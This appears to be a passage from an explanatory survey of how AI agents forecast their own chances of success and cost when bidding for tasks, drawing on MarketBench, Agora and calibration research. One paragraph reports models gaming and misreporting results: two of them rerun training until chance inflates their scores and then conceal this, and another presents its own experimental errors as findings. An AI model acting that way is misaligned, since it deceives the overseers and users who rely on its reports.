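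A preference for their own work can't be the main cause of the models' overconfidence, because they were also overconfident about each other's patches. In a check with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average chance of success of 74% and Gemini's patches 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own, at 91% compared with 72%. Both models may have been responding partly to quality, because GPT does complete more of these tasks.

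### Debaters who both expect to win

Measuring overconfidence usually requires attempting the task and grading the result. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, avoided this by having models debate each other. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 100%. If they add up to more, the pair is overconfident, whoever wins.

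Ten models took part in 60 debates on six policy questions. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The first estimates, made before the models had seen their opponents' opening speeches, averaged 72.9%. The final estimates, made after both sides had read most of each other's arguments, averaged 83.3%. In 61.7% of the debates, both models put their own chance of winning at 75% or more.

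Some of that confidence could be justified if a model knew it was stronger than most opponents. The researchers therefore also had each model debate a copy of itself and told it that its opponent was equally capable. The average estimate still started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. When the prompt also stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average estimate started at 50% but rose to 57.1% during the debate. Showing the estimates to the opponent hardly changed the starting estimates.

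College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, so the models' optimism isn't unusual. But the human estimates varied much more, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8 for the models in the main debates. Prasad and Nguyen take this as a sign that people adjust more to the situation.

The models were debating, not bidding for tasks, and they gave their first estimates only after they had started arguing. The results are still relevant to bidders, which have to judge their rivals as well as the task. An agent that overestimates its chance of winning a first-price auction will tend to ask too high a price, whereas overestimating its chance of completing the task tends to make it ask too little.

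### Measurements on newer models

Developers have since replaced nearly all the models in these experiments. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three newer models in October 2026 on tasks that an agent does by typing commands into a terminal. GLM-5.2 is a very large model and one of the strongest with publicly available weights. Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is a version of it trained further for terminal work.

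Each model read only the task description and gave five estimates of its chance of success, which the researchers averaged. They compared this average with the model's success rate over up to 32 separate attempts at the task. TBLite has 100 tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 and is harder for all three models. Each average forecast in the table is the true success rate plus the reported overconfidence.

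| Model | TBLite: true success | TBLite: average forecast | Terminal-Bench 2.1: true success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on TBLite and 15 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, far less than the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on harder software tasks. The small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

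Even GLM-5.2's forecasts were no more accurate than always forecasting its average success rate. Its Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, while a constant forecast of 73% would have scored 0.20. The small models scored 0.30 and 0.40, while constant forecasts would have scored about 0.25 and 0.24.

Stronger models are less overconfident partly because they complete more tasks, which leaves less room to overestimate their success. The best systems on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard complete 87% of the tasks, so they would be overconfident by only 13 percentage points on average even if they forecast 100% every time. An agent's overconfidence on a benchmark it has nearly mastered is therefore a poor guide to how it will bid on unfamiliar or difficult work.

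*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, examines how some of the strongest models of 2026 judge work they have already done. In one test, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new method for training language models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made their methods look better, then reported the inflated results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. This looks less like an honest misjudgment than the other errors, since the models' notes show that they knew the repeats would inflate their scores.

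Another case is harder to attribute to a motive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested models on its own office work. GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Both tests concern finished work, so they don't show how much the same models would overestimate themselves in a bid, but they do give a buyer reason not to let the winning agent grade its own results.

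### Comparing bids from different models

Forecast errors differ too much between models for a buyer to rely on the highest forecast. Suppose the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study had bid for the 100 software tasks at equal prices. Gemini, with an average forecast of 99%, would have won nearly all of them and completed about 22%. A model chosen at random would have completed 28%, and GPT would have completed 35%.

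An auction among these three models would select against skill, because the less successful models tended to overestimate their success more. The success rates have a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the overestimates have one of about 24 points. With these spreads, choosing a model at random is better than holding an auction if the correlation between success rate and overestimate is below about −0.3. Here it is roughly −0.8. Three models on one set of tasks can't establish a general correlation, but they show that real models can have errors of this kind.

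The terminal tasks give a less extreme result. At equal prices, GLM-5.2 would usually win because it has the highest average forecast, and this would be the right choice because it also has the highest success rate. If only the two small models bid, Qwen3.5-9B would tend to beat Tmax-9B despite completing fewer tasks, because Tmax-9B's extra training raised its success rate but lowered its forecasts.

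Prices can also put the weakest model ahead of the strongest. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 to the buyer, who pays only on success, and that GLM-5.2's price is $3 and Qwen3.5-9B's is $1 (both prices are invented). Based on the average TBLite forecasts, the buyer would value GLM-5.2's bid at $7 × 86%, or $6.02, and Qwen3.5-9B's at $9 × 80%, or $7.20. The buyer would choose Qwen3.5-9B but actually gain an average of $3.78 per task, compared with $5.10 from GLM-5.2.

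Subtracting each model's average overestimate from its forecasts would reverse that choice but leave errors on individual tasks. For one Terminal-Bench task involving authentication over a network connection, Suvarna and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

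## An experiment in which AI agents' forecasts set their bids

Fradkin and Krishnan's *MarketBench*, published in April 2026, turns each model's forecasts of its own performance into a price and checks how often that price would have won the work. Most studies of self-forecasts attach no consequences to the forecasts. The most overconfident model would have won most often, even though the six models as a group underestimated their own performance.

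### When an auction beats a fixed assignment

Fradkin and Krishnan's model of a cheap agent and a more expensive one gives a formula for the auction's advantage when each agent knows which tasks it can do. Let v be the value of a completed task, and let c and C be the costs of an attempt by the cheap and the expensive agent. The auction's average advantage over always using the expensive agent is

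(share only the cheap agent can do) × (v + C − c) + (share both can do) × (C − c) + (share neither can do) × C.

The first term covers tasks on which the buyer would otherwise pay the higher cost for a failure, the second covers tasks on which the buyer would otherwise overpay, and the third covers hopeless attempts. With the invented figures used earlier for this model (v = $10, c = $1, C = $4 and shares of 20%, 40% and 10%), the terms are $2.60, $1.20 and $0.40, which total $4.20. The advantage over always using the cheap agent is smaller, at $2.20.

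An overconfident cheap agent can eliminate that $2.20. If it wrongly believes it can do a fraction q of the tasks it can't do, it wins all of those tasks by asking for less, and the average gain per task falls from $7.20 to $7.20 − $2.20q. When q is 1, the auction gives the buyer the same result as always using the cheap agent. If the cheap agent is instead too cautious and doesn't bid on a fraction u of the tasks it can do, the gain falls by $3.00u, because the buyer either pays the expensive agent for those tasks or leaves them undone.

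### Six models and 93 software tasks

MarketBench tests whether real models have the knowledge this theory requires. It uses 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from public software projects, each with tests that a fix must pass. Before attempting a task, a model states its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens it expects to use. It then works on the task with a full set of tools, including a command line and the ability to run tests.

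The six models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-pro and GPT-5-mini. Their pass rates ranged only from 75% to 81%, but their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini was the most overconfident, the three GPT models were underconfident, and the two Claude models' forecasts were closest to their pass rates. Across all six models, the average forecast was 72.7% and the pass rate was 79.0%.

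Underconfidence is unusual in these studies, and the difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of it. On MarketBench, Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast was about 77%, and it completed about 81% of the tasks. On the harder tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, its average forecast was only 13 points lower, but its success rate was 54 points lower. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts were higher on the harder tasks than on MarketBench, although it completed far fewer of them. The two studies used different prompts and tools, but forecasts that change this little with difficulty will be too low on easy tasks and too high on hard ones.

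Memorization may also explain some of the high pass rates. SWE-bench Lite comes from the same collection of bug reports as SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reproducing details of the published fixes. OpenAI also audited 138 Verified tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. One test required a function name that was not in the description. A model can't foresee such a failure by judging its own ability, so the benchmark may make self-forecasts look less informative than they would be on private work with sound tests.

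### Forecasting the cost

The models predicted their token use much less accurately than their success. The median estimate was about a fifth of actual use (a ratio of 0.19). For Gemini the ratio was 0.02, according to *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Fradkin and Krishnan's blog post about the study. The paper's main text gives 0.02 as the figure for all the models, which conflicts with its appendix.

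Models still misjudge jobs after inspecting them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models explore the code and run preliminary commands before estimating their token use on 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. All eight underestimated it, and the correlation between estimated and actual use was never above 0.39. Some of the error is unavoidable, since the most expensive of four runs by the same model on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

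Models in that study also tended to use more tokens on tasks they failed. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that none did. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about two million extra. A bidder that doesn't recognise a task as too hard may therefore both overestimate its chance of payment and underestimate the cost of the attempt.

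Careful estimates also cost money. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose estimates of output tokens had the highest correlation with actual use, spent 32% as much on estimating as on doing the task. If six such agents inspected every task before bidding, their estimates would cost almost twice as much in total as doing the task. GPT-5.2's estimates cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but were only moderately accurate.

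### From a forecast to a price

MarketBench derives each bid from the model's own two forecasts. Suppose an agent spends c on an attempt, receives its price b if it succeeds and pays a penalty F if it fails. With a chance of success p, its average profit is

p·b − (1 − p)·F − c.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

b = (c + F·(1 − p)) / p.

In the simulated auctions the penalty is $2, and the buyer's reserve price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The agent wins if its bid is below the reserve, and it receives the reserve if it succeeds. These numbers make the bid very sensitive to the forecast. If we ignore token costs, an agent that forecasts less than two-thirds bids more than $1 and can't win. Around a forecast of 80%, each extra percentage point lowers the bid by about 3 cents, which raises the chance of winning by about 3 points.

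The table applies the formula to four imaginary agents. Each completes 80.6% of its tasks, the top of the range in MarketBench, and gives the same forecast for every task. Three of the forecasts are the average forecasts of real models. The calculations exclude token costs.

| Agent's forecast | Break-even bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.9%, like Gemini 3 Pro | $0.15 | 85% | 6 cents |
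| 80.6%, its true success rate | $0.48 | 52% | 11 cents |
| 76.6%, like Claude Opus 4.5 | $0.61 | 39% | 10 cents |
| 63.2%, like GPT-5.2 | $1.16 | 0% | 0 cents |

This simple calculation comes close to what Fradkin and Krishnan found. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions, and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, presumably on the few tasks where its forecast was well above its average. The two models' pass rates differed by at most 6 percentage points, so nearly all the difference in wins came from confidence.

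The models did not bid against each other, so several could win the same task. If all six had competed directly, Gemini would probably have won an even larger share, since its average forecast was the highest. The buyer would have lost few completed tasks, because the models were about equally good, but would have expected a 93% completion rate and got 81% at most.

According to the paper, Gemini also earned the most, at $0.303 per task, but this figure is harder to accept. An agent that bids about 15 cents receives an average of about 58 cents for each success and pays $2 for each failure. Gemini would have earned about 6 cents per task before token costs if it passed 81% of its tasks, and lost about 6 cents if it passed 75%. The published figure may not include the full penalty for every failure. It also conflicts with Fradkin and Krishnan's blog post, which says that an "oracle" that knows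 in advance which tasks each model can solve earns several times as much as any real model. An oracle with Gemini's pass rate could earn only about 40 cents per task, which is not several times $0.303. Until someone checks the profit calculation, the claim that overconfidence increased Gemini's profit is doubtful, though the shares of auctions won don't depend on that calculation.

The oracle shows how much a bidder could gain by forecasting its own performance better. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 per task, compared with $0.385 for its oracle. In the table's simplified setting, an agent that learned only its average success rate would raise its earnings from zero to 11 cents per task. To earn the other 29 cents or so, it would have to identify in advance which tasks it would fail.

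The $2 penalty also hides the effect of the token forecasts. Without a penalty, the bid is c/p, so an agent that forecasts a 92.9% chance of success when the true chance is 80.6% bids 13% too low. An agent that expects to use a fifth of the tokens it needs bids 80% too low. In a marketplace that withholds payment for failed work but imposes no further penalty, cost forecast errors of the size MarketBench found would distort bids much more than the errors it found in forecasts of success.

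### Giving each model its own record

As a remedy, Fradkin and Krishnan then placed a short "history card" before the forecasting question. It listed the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average forecast, the gap between the two, and the ratio of its actual to its estimated token use. If the record held at least five other tasks from the same software project, the card added separate figures for that project. For one task from the mathematics library SymPy, for example, the card showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had passed 81.5% of 92 other tasks after forecasting an average of 76.6%, and 85.7% of 21 other SymPy tasks after forecasting an average of 68.0%. The model was instructed to start from this record and adjust for the task at hand.

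| Six models together | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (pass rate 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| ECE | 0.107 | 0.062 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Median estimated tokens as a share of actual | 19% | 25% |

Brier skill compares the accuracy of a set of forecasts with that of always forecasting the average pass rate. Zero means equally accurate, and a negative score means less accurate. The card removed most of the gap, but the models' forecasts were still slightly less accurate than always forecasting the average. The token estimates improved only a little, even though the card stated how far off the earlier ones had been.

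In the simulated auctions, wins shifted from Gemini to the OpenAI models, as expected when Gemini lowered its forecasts and the OpenAI models raised theirs. But total profit fell slightly, and the gap to the oracle hardly changed. Fradkin and Krishnan explain that the card improved the models' knowledge of their general ability but gave them little information about the particular task. Their explanation fits the negative Brier skill, though the profit result relies on the same accounting as the doubtful 30-cent figure for Gemini.

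The card's design may have slightly reduced the task-by-task accuracy of the forecasts. Each card left out the current task, so the pass rate it showed was about one point lower when the model passed that task than when it failed. A model that copied this number would have given every failure a higher forecast than every success. The effect on average accuracy is tiny, but it could matter in a test of how well forecasts separate successes from failures if models stay close to the card's pass rate.

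It is also unclear why the bidder, rather than the buyer, should read the bidder's record. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked language models to predict their own behavior on a range of evaluations. The correlation between predictions and results was 0.04 when the models had only an abstract description of the evaluation, and 0.19 when they also had a record of their past behavior. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records, and models predicted themselves no better from their own history than from another model's history. If this also holds for predicting success at tasks, a buyer with the record can make the adjustment without the bidder.

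### A live trial on 50 tasks

The simulated auctions assigned no work, so Fradkin and Krishnan also let bids decide which of the six models would attempt each of 50 tasks. Every model had to submit a price, a chance of success and an expected completion time. The operator valued each completed task at 90 credits and ranked the bids by

score = p × (90 − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected running cost.

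The model with the highest positive score won. If it failed, the next-best eligible model made the second and last attempt. Models had 15 minutes and could submit only one patch per attempt, with no command line or test feedback.

The penalty for failure was proportional to 0.5 + p, where p is the winner's stated chance of success, so that an overconfident model would lose more by failing. But the score used to rank the models multiplied this penalty by the model's stated chance of failure. The deduction was proportional to 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44 for a model that claimed 60%, and to 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14 for one that claimed 90%. Stating a higher chance of success thus improved a model's rank in two ways, by raising its expected gain and by shrinking the deduction. The winner lost credits to the larger penalty only if it failed.

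| Arrangement | Tasks completed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on every task | 24 |
| Auction among six models, first run | 29 |
| Auction, rerun | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Auction with performance records | 28 |

The auction's completion rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of GPT-5.2 alone, but chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.3). The auction completed 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 did not, and GPT-5.2 completed 6 that the auction did not. The auction also had an advantage unrelated to bidding, because its second attempt always went to a different model, while GPT-5.2 had to retry its own failures. The auction used 5.8 million tokens in total and GPT-5.2 used 4.4 million, so the auction used about 10% more per completed task.

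To separate the effect of bidding from the effect of having several models, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a central router. In a single call, GPT-5.2-pro, one of the six workers, read the tasks and chose a model for each. The router completed 27 tasks, and a rerun of the auction completed 23. They attribute most of the auction's drop to Gemini, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly without its tools. They conclude that the gain in the first run came mainly from the variety of models.

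The performance records seemed to help, since the auction with them completed 28 tasks. Each model started from its past pass rate minus any past overconfidence, and could go higher only if the task looked easier than average. This rule corrects overconfident models twice. A model that had forecast 93% and passed 81% would start at 69%, while an accurate model with the same pass rate would start at 81%. The rule therefore penalizes past overconfidence as well as telling models how well they perform, and the trial can't show which of these effects mattered. Correcting forecasts also improved results in Zhou and colleagues' auction, where the agents answered questions.

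### How much 50 tasks can settle

The two runs of the same auction differed by six completed tasks, a larger gap than the one between the router and the rerun or between the auctions with and without records. Fradkin and Krishnan point this out and call any single 50-task trial imprecise. Across the two runs, the auction completed an average of 26 tasks, one fewer than the router and two more than GPT-5.2 alone. The auction with records completed 28, fewer than the first run without them.

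Variation of this size is normal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points, even with the models' random sampling turned off. On 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be about three times as large in percentage points, which is about 2.4 tasks per run and 3.4 tasks for the difference between two runs. An auction adds more variation because the bids vary too.

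A convincing comparison would need many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point improvement on 500 tasks takes about nine runs. If that result is scaled to 50 tasks, detecting the 8-point gap between the router and the auction would take about six runs of each, and detecting the 2-point gap between the router and the auction with records would take about 90 of each.

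The models' tools made a much larger difference than the method of choosing among models. On the same 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 completed 37 in the main benchmark's better-equipped environment and 24 in the live trial. Perfect selection among the models in the better environment would have raised the total to 42, five more than GPT-5.2 completed alone, and a real auction would capture only part of that gain.

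An auction among leading models would add few completed tasks, so it might be more useful for saving money. Bai and colleagues found large differences in token use even on tasks that every model solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. A buyer who knows this can choose GPT-5 without an auction. An auction would do better only if the agents could predict how their costs vary from task to task, and their forecasts of cost are weaker than their forecasts of success.

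The trial also left out the private tools and data that Fradkin and Krishnan expect to give auctions an advantage. Its tasks were short public bug reports, and the router had the task descriptions, cost estimates and summaries of each model's reputation. Krishnan still argues in *Homo Agenticus* that central planning doesn't become a solution just because the workers are software. The trial gives little evidence against that position and none for it.

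### Bids that depend on the budget

In another run, Fradkin and Krishnan gave GPT-5.2 twice as much time and a more capable coding environment. It completed 35 of the 50 tasks instead of 24, but used 321 million tokens, about 73 times as many as before. This result suggests that asking agents for a single forecast may be a mistake. Fradkin and Krishnan propose that agents should eventually bid with a schedule that gives the chance of success for each budget.

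GPT-5.2's schedule would then have at least two entries, a chance of success of about 48% with 87,000 tokens per task and 70% with 6.4 million. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the larger budget would be worth buying only if the buyer valued the completed task at more than about $29. Fradkin and Krishnan leave such schedules for later work, since an agent that can't forecast its chance of success at one budget is unlikely to forecast it well at several.

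## Correcting forecasts before comparing them

A buyer that keeps records can correct inflated forecasts before it ranks the bids. The usual method is shrinkage, which moves every forecast towards the average:

corrected forecast = average + k × (forecast − average).

The factor k is the variance of the agents' true skill divided by the variance of their forecasts. Suppose agents complete 78% of tasks on average and also forecast 78% on average. The standard deviation is 5 points for their true success rates and 15 points for their forecast errors. The variance of the forecasts is then 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025, of which skill contributes 0.0025, so k is 0.1. A forecast of 93% is 15 points above average, but only a tenth of that is likely to be skill, so the corrected forecast is 79.5%.

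If the agents are overconfident on average, the buyer corrects each forecast by taking its difference from the average forecast, scaling that difference down, and adding it to the agents' average success rate. In the earlier example, the five bidders forecast 60% on average but completed 50% of tasks, and the winner forecast about 78%. The winner's corrected forecast is 50% + 0.1 × 18 points, or about 52%, which matches the share of tasks it completed.

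The correction remains accurate after the buyer picks the agent with the highest forecast, because it gives the average skill of agents with that forecast. If skill and errors are independent from one agent to the next, the buyer learns nothing more about the winner from the rivals' lower forecasts, and so can use the same k for two bidders or for ten.

Shrinkage raises forecasts that are below average, whereas the correction at Yahoo's advertising exchange subtracted a multiple of the standard error from every estimate.

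### When the correction changes the winner

If the same k applies to every agent, the forecasts keep their order, so the same agent wins when prices are equal and only the promised success rate changes. When prices differ, the winner can change, because correction brings the forecasts closer together and price matters more. Suppose a completed task is worth $10 and the buyer pays only on success. One agent asks $5 and forecasts 93%, and another asks $4.50 and forecasts 78%. Before correction, the bids are worth $4.65 and $4.29 to the buyer. After correction, the first is worth $3.98, which is less than the second, so the second agent wins.

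Correcting the forecasts can also change the winner at equal prices if some agents' forecasts are more reliable than others'. An agent whose errors have a standard deviation of 5 points has a k of 0.5, so its forecast of 85% is corrected to 81.5%. The less reliable agent's forecast of 93% is corrected to 79.5%, so the more reliable agent wins.

This kind of correction solves the earlier problem in which an agent that completed 60% of its tasks kept winning work from one that completed 70%. The weaker agent forecast 80% or 40% at random. Its past completion rate would be 60% after either forecast, so its k would be zero and its corrected forecast would always be 60%. The better agent would then win every task, and the buyer's completion rate would rise from 65% to 70%.

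*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) adds a separate factor λ for each option, which multiplies the general variance τ of true effects. For a given λ, an option keeps a share λτ/(λτ + σ²) of its lead, where σ² is the error variance of that option's estimate. λ follows a distribution in which large values are rare but possible, so an option with an outstanding and precise estimate keeps more of its lead than it would under ordinary shrinkage. A buyer might want this if one agent really is far better than the rest.

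### Estimating k

The buyer can see how much the forecasts vary, but it needs results to find out how much of that variation comes from differences in skill. It can plot success rates against forecasts and fit a straight line, whose slope is an estimate of k. This method also allows for any link between skill and overconfidence. For the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested on difficult software tasks, the slope is about −0.24, so the buyer can't safely assume that k is positive.

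In *Calibration Matters*, Fan, Si and Zhang (2022) estimate k without using results. They studied companies that bid for advertising space on behalf of many advertisers. Such a company predicts how likely a viewer is to click on each ad and enters the ads with the highest predictions. It trains its model on ads that won earlier auctions, but then uses the model on a much larger pool, including kinds of ad that the company has never shown.

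Their method trains the prediction model twice on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Differences between the two models' predictions for the same ad measure the noise. The correction is then

k = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (variance of predictions across all ads).

The method applies this shrinkage to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than to the probability p, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of the ads.

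Fan and colleagues tested the new correction on 15 million ad records from the company Criteo, after altering the test data so that clicks were rarer than in the training data. Among the 2% of ads with the highest predictions, the uncorrected model overestimated clicks by 3.2%. Four standard calibration methods, fitted to labeled data that resembled the training set, left an overestimate of 1.6–2.3%. Adding the new correction to them reduced the overestimate to 0.9–1.6%. On its own, the new correction underestimated clicks by an average of 0.4%, though its results varied more between runs.

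A buyer could copy this method by asking each agent for the same forecast several times. That would reveal random noise but not consistent overconfidence, so a buyer of language models' work still needs actual results to check the forecasts against.

### Corrected bids in Agora

Zhou and colleagues correct forecasts in Agora, their auction for the separate steps in answering a question. A language model first plans at most four steps, and a program merges steps that depend closely on each other. Every eligible agent then reads each step and replies with a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that it can do the step correctly.

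Agora corrects this number in two stages. The first stage uses public benchmark questions with known answers, which Zhou and colleagues sorted into groups of similar questions. For a new step, Agora finds the most similar group, rescales and shifts the confidence using that group's settings, and replaces the result with the success rate observed for forecasts in the same range. For example, if forecasts of about 90% on similar questions came true 60% of the time, the agent enters the auction with a forecast of 60%.

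The second stage adapts the correction during use:

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β.

An α below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a negative β lowers them all. Agora adjusts both numbers after each result it can check, for instance by running tests on code. If it has no reliable way to check results, it uses only the first stage.

The step then goes to the agent with the highest score. In the main experiments, the score's penalty for price and slowness was so small that it only broke ties. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks. For SPIQA, which asks about scientific papers, it shows the percentage of answers that met a strict quality standard.

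| | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | SciCode (scientific code) | SPIQA (scientific papers) | MathVision (visual mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 89.5 | 68.1 | 44.2 | 48.2 | 53.3 |
| Auction, raw forecasts | 90.0 | 67.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Auction, corrected forecasts | 93.3 | 71.9 | 44.4 | 56.9 | 55.3 |

With raw forecasts, the auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks. On SciCode and MathVision, it did no better than picking a model at random, which scored 42.3 and 50.0. Correcting the forecasts improved every result. Lowering all the agents' forecasts in the same way would not have changed the winners, so the improvement suggests that the correction lowered some agents' forecasts more than others'.

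The auction accounts for at most part of the gain over a single model. On MMLU-Pro, splitting questions into steps raised the single model's score from 68.1 to 70.0 without any auction. The auction with corrected forecasts scored 70.7, and it reached 71.9 only when the second stage could learn from the correct answers. Without that feedback, bidding added 0.7 points, which is within the sampling error for 2,000 questions. On AIME, the correction raised the number of problems solved by one out of 30.

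SPIQA is the most convincing case, because the two competing models had different strengths. Grok found the relevant material 85% of the time, compared with 67% for Qwen, but Qwen gave more answers that met the strict standard. The auction gave Grok 81% of the retrieval steps and Qwen about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly harder ones. However, the data used for the correction included other SPIQA questions. For SciCode, the closest data came from competitive programming, and Zhou and colleagues blame this mismatch for the weak result. A simpler method, which samples a cheap model several times and calls the stronger one if the answers disagree, scored 45.4 on SciCode, a point more than the corrected auction.

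Another test used 500 questions that require combining several facts. Zhou and colleagues fitted a very simple correction using 200 other questions, and it raised the auction's score from 51.4 to 54.3. But a router that chose a model by looking up the most similar known question, without any bids, scored 54.1. This suggests that much of the useful information was in the models' records, not in their forecasts.

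The correction needs enough checked results from similar work. For unfamiliar tasks, Zhou and colleagues suggest giving the work to the strongest agent or requiring a bigger lead before choosing another.

### Forecasts on the tasks an agent wins

A correction based on all tasks can still leave forecasts too high on the tasks an agent wins. The first stage of Agora's correction has this weakness because it learns from benchmark questions regardless of which agent would have won them. In the earlier example of tasks with hidden complications, agents that saw no complications forecast a 70% chance of success. That forecast was right over all tasks, but with five bidders the winner completed only 55%.

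The buyer could look up how often past winners with a 70% forecast succeeded, and use that rate, 55%, in place of the forecast. But the rate depends on the number of bidders. In the same example, the winner completes 65% of its tasks with two bidders, 55% with five and 51% with ten. A correction learned from auctions with two bidders would therefore overstate the winner's success rate by 10 points in auctions with five.

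The buyer can do better by using all the bids. In the example, agents that see a complication forecast 30%, so the buyer can tell from the bids how many of the five agents noticed one.

| Agents forecasting 70%, out of five | Winner's actual chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 87% |
| 5 | 90% |

When one agent forecasts 70%, there is reason to be confident if the other four agree, but reason to refuse the task if they forecast 30%. Ordinary shrinkage corrects each forecast separately, so it ignores whether the other agents agree. The table assumes that a complication affects every agent and that the agents inspect the task independently. If they share a base model and overlook the same complications, their agreement is much weaker evidence that the forecast is right.

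### Learning only from awarded tasks

A buyer usually sees results only for the tasks it awards. *Naive Calibration* (Antler and Bachi, 2024) analyzes a decision-maker who uses such records to correct new estimates. The decision-maker compares past estimates with results, finds that the estimates were too high on average, and subtracts the average difference from every new estimate.

The subtraction makes the decision-maker choosier, which changes the records it learns from next. In an earlier version of the paper, Antler and Bachi (2022) trace this process for an entrepreneur choosing projects, and their example also works for tasks. Suppose the true chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time the forecast equals the true chance, and otherwise it is a random number from the same range, so the forecasts are right on average. An award pays off if the true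 chance is at least 40%, and the buyer initially believes the forecasts.

| Round | Lowest forecast accepted | Average forecast on awarded tasks | Tasks completed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 3 | 52.5% | 76.3% | 63.1% | 13.1 points |
| Final | 53.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% | 13.3 points |

Each correction widens the gap the buyer sees next, until the minimum forecast settles at 53.3%. The right minimum is 30%, because in this example k is 0.5 and the average is 50%, so a forecast of 30% means a 40% chance. The buyer therefore refuses worthwhile tasks, and would have done better to take the forecasts at face value.

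The simple subtraction sometimes helps. In another of Antler and Bachi's examples, project values average zero with a standard deviation of 1, the estimates have independent errors with the same standard deviation, and a project costs 1. The right policy is to accept only estimates of at least 2. Someone who believes the estimates accepts anything above 1, while someone who subtracts the average gap accepts only estimates of at least about 2.34, which is closer to the right cutoff. Subtraction helps here because only exceptional projects are worth doing and their estimates are badly inflated. It did harm in the task example because an average task was already worth awarding.

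The mistake is subtracting the same amount from every forecast. High forecasts need a large reduction, and low ones may need an increase. In the task example, the buyer can solve the problem by fitting a straight line to forecasts and results. This works even though the buyer has results only for awarded tasks, because the true relation is a straight line and the buyer chose tasks by their forecasts alone. Antler and Bachi show that if the relation curves, the fitted line can make the buyer too strict or too lenient.

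Bidders can make the same mistake. Antler and Bachi consider a second-price auction where bidders learn what an object was worth to them only if they win it. These bidders subtract their average past disappointment from each new estimate, an amount that grows with the number of bidders. The bidder with the highest estimate still wins, but it pays less on average than it would if all bidders interpreted their estimates correctly. In a task auction, agents that learned this way would add too much to their prices, and the buyer would pay more.

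### Records that leave out the forecasts

The error can go the other way if the records contain results but not the original forecasts. Antler and Bachi contrast their model with a 2018 model by Philippe Jehiel, in which an entrepreneur forms a new impression of each past project and compares it with the result. These projects had all passed an earlier selection, so they did better than untested projects that make the same impression, and the entrepreneur becomes too optimistic.

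A buyer would repeat this mistake if it tested an agent's reliability by asking for new forecasts of old tasks. Suppose the buyer in the task example awarded every task with an original forecast of at least 40% and then obtained a second, independent forecast for each. Awarded tasks with a second forecast of 30% would succeed 50% of the time, compared with only 40% for new tasks with the same forecast.

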